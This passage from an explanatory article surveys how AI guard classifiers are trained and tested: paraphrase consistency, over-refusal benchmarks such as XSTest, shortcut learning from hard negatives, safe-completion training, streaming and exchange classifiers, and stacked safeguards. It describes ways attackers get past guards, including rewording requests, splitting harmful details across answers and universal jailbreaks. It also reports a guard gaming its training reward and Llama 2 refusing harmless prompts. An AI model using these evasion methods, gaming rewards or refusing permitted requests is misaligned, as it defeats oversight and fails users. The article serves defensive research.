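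For example, five paraphrases might have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. The last two scores create a long upper tail, so the skew-aware target is 0.25, and the loss is 0.23. A plain average would set the target at 0.46. Training with the skew-aware target lowers the 0.95 score towards the others instead of raising the others towards it.

For the three larger guards in the study, the share of confidently unsafe verdicts that a paraphrase could overturn fell from about 50% before training to about 10% afterwards. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain average as the target, verdicts also became steadier, but this was partly because all scores drifted towards safe, and accuracy fell.

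Training also improved calibration, which is how well a guard's scores match real frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated guard scores at 0.8 are safe. Calibration error fell by up to 40%. Pinneri and Louizos also report the reverse effect, in which temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, led to fewer changed verdicts among answers with uncertain scores. But temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't have changed any verdicts, only which answers counted as uncertain.

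A guard can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma guard had the lowest average rate of changed verdicts, 6.5%, but its accuracy was 49%. Because the training target comes from the guard's own scores, this training can't correct a guard that rates a harmful answer as safe in every phrasing.

The method carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Confidently unsafe verdicts became steadier in all six guards, but confidently safe ones became less steady in three. Pinneri and Louizos targeted natural variation in wording and did not test deliberate attacks.

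### Harmless requests that look harmful

A classifier trained on harmful text can start to flag harmless text that resembles it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests chatbots for this problem with 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent acts in video games. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions made with the smallest possible edits, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. These help identify models that score well on the safe prompts only because they answer everything.

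Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 replied that it could not help with illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to *lexical overfitting*, an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

OR-Bench is a much larger collection with a similar purpose. Its prompts are harmless but touch on harmful subjects, mostly indirectly. Sharma and colleagues used it when setting thresholds, allowing their classifiers to raise the refusal rate on its prompts by at most five percentage points.

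Prompts like these also seem to be obvious training material. Developers call harmless examples that resemble harmful ones hard negatives, and add them to the training data to teach a classifier to tell the two apart.

### What a guard learns from each kind of example

Karne tested this idea, among others, after measuring how many indirect requests existing guards missed. Karne used 450 of the study's 647 harmful requests for training and 197 for testing, keeping all three wordings of each request in the same set. Karne then trained several versions of Qwen3Guard on balanced harmful and harmless examples and reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

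The table shows recall on the 105 test requests that the target model answered when they were worded indirectly. The last column shows average recall over 24 sets of harmful requests from other benchmarks.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
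| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for drifting | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

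Training on the original wordings helped only modestly, probably because nearly all of them were direct or blunt. Adding indirect and blunt versions of the same 450 requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly. All the rewritten indirect requests in its training data were labelled "unsafe," so indirect phrasing had become a sign of harm.

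The same guard flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts in their original wording, so the usual check on ordinary traffic would have missed this mistake. Indirect wording may not have been the only cause. A language model had rewritten many of the harmful training requests and none of the harmless ones, so the guard could have learned to recognise that model's style.

Rewriting 450 harmless prompts at the same three levels addresses both possibilities, because indirect phrasing and the rewriter's style then appear under both labels. False positives on indirect requests fell to 1.1%, while recall stayed at 89%. A looser threshold can't explain the improvement, because the original guard caught only 68% of the same requests even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary harmless prompts.

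Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the training set with the original wordings, and the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign that a request was safe. Its recall unexpectedly fell from 42% to 4%, below the untrained guard's 24%.

A rough count shows how easily this could happen. About 2% of the original harmful requests were indirect, or roughly 10 of the 450 used for training. Karne repeated the harmful requests six times to match the number of harmless ones, which gives about 60 indirect harmful examples. If all 1,350 OR-Bench prompts count as indirect, a guard that labels every indirect training example safe is right 96% of the time. Persuasive requests and many jailbreaks are also indirect, and the retrained guard caught none of the test requests that relied on persuasion.

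This guard produced no false positives on the harmless indirect requests and fewer on XSTest than before. A developer who added OR-Bench to reduce wrongful refusals, and then measured only those, would have concluded that the addition worked.

Adding OR-Bench did less visible damage when the training data already had three wordings under both labels. Recall on the test requests stayed at about 90%, because the harmful indirect examples contradicted the shortcut. But recall on the other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, its level before any training, and recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to under 4%.

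The guards also used alarming words as a shortcut. Every guard trained on harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts flagged over 10% of XSTest's safe prompts, because words such as "kill" rarely appeared in the harmless examples. Karne therefore added 450 safe requests containing such words, each in three wordings, which lowered the XSTest rate from 9.4% to 6.8%. Using 1,500 of these requests instead of 450 made no real difference.

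A further reduction to 4.8% came from a distillation term, which penalises the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless examples. The loss for a harmless example became

−log p(safe) + w · KL(new verdict ‖ original verdict)

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and w sets the strength of the penalty. These two changes together cost 13 percentage points of recall on persuasive requests, so a developer still has to choose between missing attacks and refusing innocent questions.

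Karne's general lesson is that a classifier learns a style as a shortcut when that style appears under only one label in training. Hard negatives therefore need harmful counterparts in the same style. XSTest follows this principle with its minimal edits, although it was designed for testing. Before training, developers can check for potential shortcuts by sorting the examples by style and looking for any style that is nearly always labelled safe or nearly always unsafe.

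Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in three wordings cut that to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%. However, the retrained guard flagged 30% of XSTest's safe prompts, and 13% after the extra steps, so the false positive rate after training varies a lot between guards.

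### Guards that reason about intent

Some developers train a guard model to write out its reasoning about what the user wants before it gives a verdict. They hope this will make the verdict depend less on how the request is framed.

In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples. For each one, GPT-4o-mini received the correct label and wrote a few sentences about the request's framing and apparent purpose. Recall on a set of disguised harmful prompts rose from 51% to 92%, but the trained guard also wrongly flagged 142 of 945 harmless prompts, about 100 more than before. Many of these prompts used role-play or touched on sensitive subjects. One asked for an editor's opinion of a controversial article.

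Most of the improvement came from the labels. A guard trained on the same examples without the reasoning reached 85% recall on the disguised prompts and had a better overall F1 score. Training with the reasoning added about 8 percentage points of recall, but precision on prompts with adversarial framing fell from 79% to 71%. Asking the original guard to reason without any training did not help.

Lin and colleagues argue that this is more than a lower threshold, because precision rose slightly on ordinary prompts but fell on disguised ones. That is a fair point, but the same pattern would appear if the guard had learned to treat role-play and fictional framing as signs of harm. The harmless prompts it flagged suggest that this is at least part of what happened. All the results come from a single training run.

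*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with four labels: completely harmless, borderline harmless, borderline harmful and completely harmful. The guard refuses only completely harmful requests. It rewrites borderline harmful ones to remove the dangerous part, then passes them to the target model. This avoids some guesses about a user's purpose, because an honest user still gets an answer to most of the question.

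Shen and colleagues trained the guard on about 163,000 requests with reasoning written by another language model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels and safe, useful rewrites. Their largest version averaged an F1 of 99.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 77.9% for the best competing guard. With that version in front of GPT-4o, five jailbreak methods succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 40% without a guard.

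The F1 comparison is much weaker evidence for IntentionReasoner than it looks. When IntentionReasoner labels a harmless request "borderline harmful", this doesn't count as a wrongful refusal, while any wrong label counts against the other guards. Four of the six benchmarks also come from datasets whose training portions Shen and colleagues used.

Shen and colleagues included WildGuard's verdicts on the rewritten requests in the reward during training, then used WildGuard again to judge rewrites in the final test. F1 rose from 93.8% to 99.4% during reinforcement learning, and some of that gain could come from learning to get favourable verdicts from WildGuard. The researchers did notice a simpler form of proxy gaming, in which the guard earned reward by copying the original request when the training examples were too hard.

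The jailbreak results don't have the same scoring problem, but the test used only 50 harmful requests, and none of the attacks was designed to fool this guard. For three of the five methods, the researchers generated attacks on an unguarded model and reused them. For the other two, they used prompts that other researchers had released.

### Attacks outside the training data

The main objection to adversarial training is that it covers attacks developers already know about, as Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 did, while an adaptive attacker looks for others. If so, each round of training would mostly improve the classifier against the previous round's attacks.

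Some results count against a strong version of this objection, because they show that a defence can learn to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises. The second Constitutional Classifiers achieved their 95% refusal rate on techniques left out of the training variations. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts some of the target model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training also included two families of jailbreak.

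Other defences did much worse on attacks they hadn't seen. WildGuard was trained on adversarial examples, yet it had one of the largest drops in recall on Young's new prompts. Karne's guard trained on three wordings under both labels improved from 8% to 36% on persuasive requests, but only from 68% to 69% on a group of mostly jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues trained a target model to resist successful attacks, the resistance often didn't transfer, for example from ordinary text to code.

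All of these tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they usually overstate protection against an adaptive attacker, who in effect searches for the maximum in the min-max objective.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by Constitutional Classifiers and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held over 300,000 chats and together spent about 3,700 hours. No participant got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. By the end of the seventh day, four had succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

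In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two more classes of attack that got past this generation of classifiers. Experts using automated tools also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate system that had survived a bug bounty.

Adversarial training can't stop every attack, as the objection says, but it can make attacks much harder. Finding one universal jailbreak took thousands of hours, whereas rewording a request to get past an ordinary guard takes little effort. The effort required also depends on what the operator does during the attack. Participants in the public trial could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, attackers would have to judge the answers themselves, and the company could investigate accounts with many blocked requests and retrain the classifiers on what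 it found before anyone reached the eighth question.

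## Judging the answer as well as the request

A user can make a harmful request as polite or vague as they like, but the answer only helps them if it contains usable information, such as instructions for making a poison. A check on the answer examines the text that could do the harm, however the user worded the request. It can also let through a useless reply to a disguised request, since that reply does no harm.

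Karne's softened requests suggest that judging the answer as well could help considerably. Most of Gemma's answers to them gave the help it had refused when asked bluntly, so a classifier that judged the answers would have had the harmful content in its input.

Some answers, though, are harmful only when certain people have them. For example, a security tester and an intruder might both want the results of a network scan. Other answers make little sense without the earlier conversation. "Use the second one and double the dose" could be advice about tomato feed or about poisoning someone.

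### Rewarding safe answers during training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, teaches the target model itself to judge its answer rather than the request. OpenAI illustrates the problem with judging requests using two detailed versions of the fireworks question that ask for the same information. Its older model o3 answered one in full but refused the other, which was only slightly more explicit.

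OpenAI first changed the basis of its policy on illicit behaviour from whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the model's response would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a usable procedure.

Training then has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples:

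1. OpenAI takes a safety-related prompt and adds the written policy for that subject, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and a safer alternative.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers.
4. The target model trains on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The policy text is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it.

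The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score s from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and the other gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by clearly explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. These made-up scores illustrate the rule.

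| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions that clearly break the policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full instructions that slightly break it | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A general explanation with safe sources | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A bare refusal gets almost as little reward as a dangerous answer, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. But the slight violation gets more reward than the fully compliant explanation. OpenAI describes the method as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, yet multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness unless the safety scores for borderline answers are low enough.

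The user's intent still matters in this scheme. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give anyone else.

### What the two comparisons found

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two pairs of models. The controlled pair is better evidence about the method because its models, both set up like the smaller reasoning model o4-mini, differed only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, but it is better evidence about what users got.

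The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and each tested model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policies, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. This grader also sorted the prompts by apparent intent, using only their wording, and OpenAI notes that it sometimes labelled arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

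| Type of prompt | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | Production pair: safety | Production pair: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point on the 4-point scale | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The improvement in safety on dual-use prompts matters most here, because their wording doesn't establish the user's purpose. Safety on these prompts also improved in the controlled pair, so GPT-5's greater ability can't be the whole explanation. In the same pair, though, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

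The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain one or two points by explaining its refusals and suggesting an alternative. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative scores 3.

OpenAI's grader applied the same content policies that the safety reward used in training, so the models may have partly learned what such a grader accepts. OpenAI also had people who didn't see the policies compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison.

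| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: share rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Production pair: share rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Production pair: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. People found the safe-completion models much more helpful and somewhat safer. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

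This drop in the worst answers fits OpenAI's separate measurements of severity. A grader without access to the policies rated unsafe answers by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3 overall, so the share of its unsafe answers that were seriously harmful didn't fall just because it gave more mildly harmful ones. It gave fewer than 15 moderately or highly harmful answers for every 43 from o3. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on the biology prompts, but the safe-completion model's failures were less severe and it scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

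Some of this protection comes from withholding details that honest experts could use. GPT-5 declined to give the electrical figures in the fireworks question and referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed technician who wanted the numbers would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3, though much more than from an outright refusal.

A developer can also improve refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's activations while it writes, so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. This helps honest users a little, but doesn't correct any mistakes about whom to refuse.

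The 2025 tests used prompts from ordinary traffic, so they don't show how safe-completion training holds up against someone who keeps adapting their requests.

### Safe completions in later models

OpenAI has kept the approach. The GPT-6 Astra system card uses the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that don't break OpenAI's policies, as the main metric on its difficult safety tests. OpenAI ran these tests without the separate classifiers and reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them. Its October 2026 system cards for GPT-6.1 Terra and for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also have sections on safe completions.

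A model that refused everything would have a perfect safe completion rate, so that rate should be reported with a measure of wrongful refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on both. It did on the general tests, but its wrongful refusals rose slightly on the biology tests.

For agents, OpenAI grades the actions as well as the final message, since an agent can do something harmful and then describe it innocently. Astra's card also covers attackers that adapt over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This reflects the problem of repeated searching much more closely than an average over single prompts does. Astra did better than earlier models, including against attackers unlike those used in its training.

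OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. Attacker models wrote the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card to defeat earlier GPT models. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity set the same way, the choice of prompts accounts for part of Sol's low score.

With OpenAI's Astra, the answer a user gets can again depend on an estimate of who they are, although OpenAI bases that estimate on more than one request. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Astra then declines a wider range of dual-use help, and it scored 0.977 for safe completion in biology at this setting.

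Training of this kind can also get worse between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026), describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when its biology classifiers were switched off. Earlier models had refused them in the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem.

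An output classifier may block less because the target model produces fewer bad outputs, so its block rate alone is a poor measure of how well it works. In its safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reports that the block rate at the image-generation stage was 22% for the base model and 6.7% for the version that reasons first. OpenAI attributes the difference to safe-completion training, which teaches the reasoning version to turn a bad request into a safe picture.

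### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

An output classifier is a separate model that judges the target model's answer. The simplest kind runs only once the answer is complete. But chatbots usually show their answers word by word, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that the user may already have read the harmful part before such a classifier flags it.

An operator can hold back the whole answer until the check is complete. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) proposes this for assistants that discuss health. A judge model, preferably from a different family than the model that wrote the draft, reads it while simple scanners look for content such as calorie targets. The user sees the draft only if every check passes. If one fails or is uncertain, the system refuses or escalates the case. Holding back the answer prevents partial leaks, but the user has to wait for the complete answer.

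A streaming classifier avoids the wait by scoring the answer as it is generated. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which has one component that judges the prompt and another that labels each new token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The surrounding system can stop the answer as soon as an unsafe label appears.

When a classifier stops an answer midway, the user keeps whatever has already appeared. If it stops the answer at the seventh step of a ten-step procedure, the user has the first six steps. How much that matters depends on where the important details are. If the classifier stops an honest user's answer by mistake, the user loses the rest and may be left with incomplete code that won't run.

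An operator could compromise by holding back only the most recent text. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a delay of 200 tokens adds four seconds at the start, and the classifier can then read 200 tokens further than the user. Harm that takes more than 200 tokens to become apparent would still get through.

The beginning of an answer is often ambiguous. A paragraph on how locks work could lead into advice on choosing a lock or instructions for opening someone else's. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, which predicts how harmful the likely continuations are instead of waiting for a clear violation. It stopped more unsafe answers in time, and missed fewer, than a comparable system trained to find the point where harm begins. However, the earlier a classifier stops an answer, the more of the answer it has to guess, and if it stops the answer before the first word, it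 is judging only the request.

Ambiguous openings also complicate training. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Training labels usually apply to whole exchanges, so the paragraph is labelled "harmful" once and "harmless" once, and ordinary training pushes its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this when they trained an activation probe to score Claude's answers as it wrote them.

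They started by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens. If z is the score at one token, expressed as log-odds, the smoothed score at position t is

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6, the average is about −3.4, so a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If all 16 tokens score +2, the average is +2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm.

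The training loss then weighted each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at that position. If the opening has a smoothed score of −4 and a later passage has +2, the later passage gets about 400 times as much weight, so the probe can give the opening a low score without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm. This is useful because a single alarm cuts off the answer, and a long answer gives the classifier many chances to raise one. With 50 independent checks that each have a 0.01% false positive rate, about 0.5% of harmless answers would stop early. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together.

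On a fixed set of jailbreaks, each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. But Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the answer, which they acknowledge may understate the attackers' success. An attack would count as stopped even if the alarm came in the last sentence, when a user reading the answer as it appeared would already have nearly all of it.

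### Judging the request and answer together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for requests and another for answers. In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which the harm was hard to recognise from either the request or the answer alone. They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request.

1. The exchange classifier scores the request before the target model replies, as an ordinary input classifier would.
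2. If the score is below the threshold, the target model starts to answer.
3. The classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time taking into account the request and everything written so far.
4. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the process continues to the end.

The system stores its computations on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. The researchers didn't need a special training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it both sides of the exchange.

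To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to find a way of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automatic grader judged it at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that got answers to more than five questions was a high-risk failure. The researchers set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

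| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk failures | 13 | 2 |
| High-risk failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
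| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. The rate did fall that much, but the two systems had only 15 high-risk failures between them. If they had been equally robust and those failures had fallen at random across all the queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

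The count of attacks that answered every question is even less informative, because at the older system's rate we would expect 1.3 such attacks in 226,000 queries, and there was one. The time needed to find an attack is clearer evidence for the exchange classifier, but the 100-hour figure is one red-teamer's own estimate for a single attack.

The systems also protected different target models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this made little difference, because Anthropic's earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is a bigger concern. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older output classifier was a smaller internal model, which is why the new system cost 50% more to run. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using a more capable classifier rather than from showing it the request.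 Testing an output-only classifier built on the same Haiku model would have separated the two explanations.

Even so, the exchange classifier is probably the better design. It has all the information the separate classifiers have, plus the connection between the request and the answer, and in this comparison it refused about half as much live traffic. Anthropic later reduced the extra computation by running its larger classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

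### Whether output checks escape proxy gaming

A request classifier is easy to game because the user can change the wording and still get the same answer. To get past an output check, the attacker has to change the answer itself, which is what they want. The content of an answer is therefore the kind of hard-to-manipulate feature that Hardt and colleagues recommended relying on. The attacker also can't write the answer directly. They have to find a request that makes the target model produce text that is useful to them but looks harmless enough to pass.

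The accuracy that Claude lost on a science exam when Cunningham and colleagues tested disguised formats supports this argument.

The opposing argument is that an output classifier still bases its score on wording. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing an answer often overturned a guard's confident "unsafe" verdict. If an attacker can get the target model to use such a paraphrase, the answer passes the check with little or no loss of content.

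An attacker can also spread the harmful content over several answers. Suppose a project needs ten details and the classifier blocks any answer with more than three. The attacker can collect all ten from four answers that each pass, because the classifier checks each answer separately. Trajectory Labs' testers used much the same approach against Claude Fable 5.1.

Developers can also over-optimise an output score. Safe-completion training relies on learned scores for safety and helpfulness, so it carries the same risk that Lee and colleagues found when they used WildGuard as a reward.

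Output checks can therefore still be gamed, but they can make gaming much harder. How much harder depends on the subject. When the danger lies in precise technical detail, as with making a nerve agent, the classifier can look for that detail, and an answer without it is of little use to an attacker. But when an attacker wants an ordinary, correct answer, such as a list of software flaws, there is nothing to disguise, and the output check adds almost no information about intent.

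The attacker's expertise also matters. An expert can often fill a gap in an incomplete answer or notice that a disguise has introduced a mistake, but a novice may not know anything is wrong until the procedure fails, and then has to come back with more questions. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra makes a similar assumption about biology. The company worries less about a single response getting past one safeguard because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, and each answer gives a classifier another chance to catch them.

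## Stacking safeguards and whether they fail together

Every safeguard misses some harmful requests, so operators put several around the same model. OpenAI, for example, protects GPT-6 Astra with refusal training, a topic classifier, a slower monitor that reads the response, and account reviews. If any one safeguard can stop a request, a harmful request succeeds only when all of them miss it. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful requests that get past every safeguard.

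The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. This calculation is valid only if a harmful request that fools one safeguard is no more likely than any other harmful request to fool the next.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

For two layers that judge the same input,

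joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate miss rates and r is the correlation of their misses. The term p₁p₂ is the rate under independence. The rest of the formula is the covariance of the misses, which is positive when the layers tend to miss the same inputs. The table shows the result when both layers miss 10%.

| Correlation r | Joint miss rate | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
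|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At r = 0.43, another layer still halves the misses, so it may well be worth adding. But the joint miss rate is almost five times the product of the layers' individual miss rates.

A low correlation (r) between two layers' misses doesn't guarantee that the layers complement each other. If one layer misses 1% of harmful inputs and the other misses 50%, r can't exceed about 0.10, even when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one does. A developer should therefore check the joint miss rate as well as the correlation.

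### Why false alarms add up

A request is blocked if any layer flags it, so adding layers can stop more harmful requests but can also block more harmless ones. Suppose seven layers each flag 1% of harmless requests. If their false alarms are independent, the stack flags 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%, of harmless requests. If all seven flag the same requests, the total stays at 1%.

Stacked layers catch fewer harmful requests if they tend to miss the same ones, but they also raise fewer false alarms in total if they tend to wrongly flag the same harmless ones. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms in total has to make each layer flag fewer requests whenever they add another. Each layer then misses more harmful requests than it did alone, so the stack improves only if the new layer catches more than enough to offset those extra misses.

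### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often the misses of different gates overlap. The gates check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. Yang used 1,119 actions from three collections, each labelled allow, warn or block. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The other four were general-purpose chat models acting as judges. These are the results for two pairs on the 560 actions labelled block:

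| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The correlation between the two judges works out at about 0.43. Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

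where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the extra judge is worth about a third of a layer. Under Yang's stricter way of counting misses, any two of the original judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth 1.65. The rules plus any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the original judges, the pairs were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

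A gate's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang tried adding either the rules or the remaining judge to each of the four possible groups of three judges. Summed over the groups, the rules caught 86 misses and the remaining judge caught 22.

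Under the strict count, a gate that refers an action to a person has missed it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate was 9.8% under the strict count and 1.4% if referrals counted as catches. The choice of count reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The higher figure applies to an operator with nobody to review the referrals.

The rules did well only on the two of three collections that developers had used to tune or patch them, where they missed about 6% of dangerous actions. On the third, which includes cloud credentials and software supply chains, they missed 52.9%. Yang also tried another team's collection of risky shell commands. Every gate missed most of those, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A formal test did not establish independence even on the main data.

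No attacker adapted to the gates, either. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Rules would probably do even worse as intent classifiers. A rule for agents can match the command that deletes a database, but a rule for chat requests would mostly have to match words, which users can change with almost no effort.

### Seven safeguards under attack

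Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, included attackers who adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak: a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual tokens, a guard model, two activation probes, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a wrapper that slightly scrambles several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. An automated attacker then tried to get help with 100 harmful tasks.

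Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, using prompts designed to beat it | Whether attackers can get help with the same harmful tasks past both safeguards |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Whether both miss the same inputs |
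| Assembled-stack residual | Attack the whole stack at once | How often attackers beat the system that users would face |

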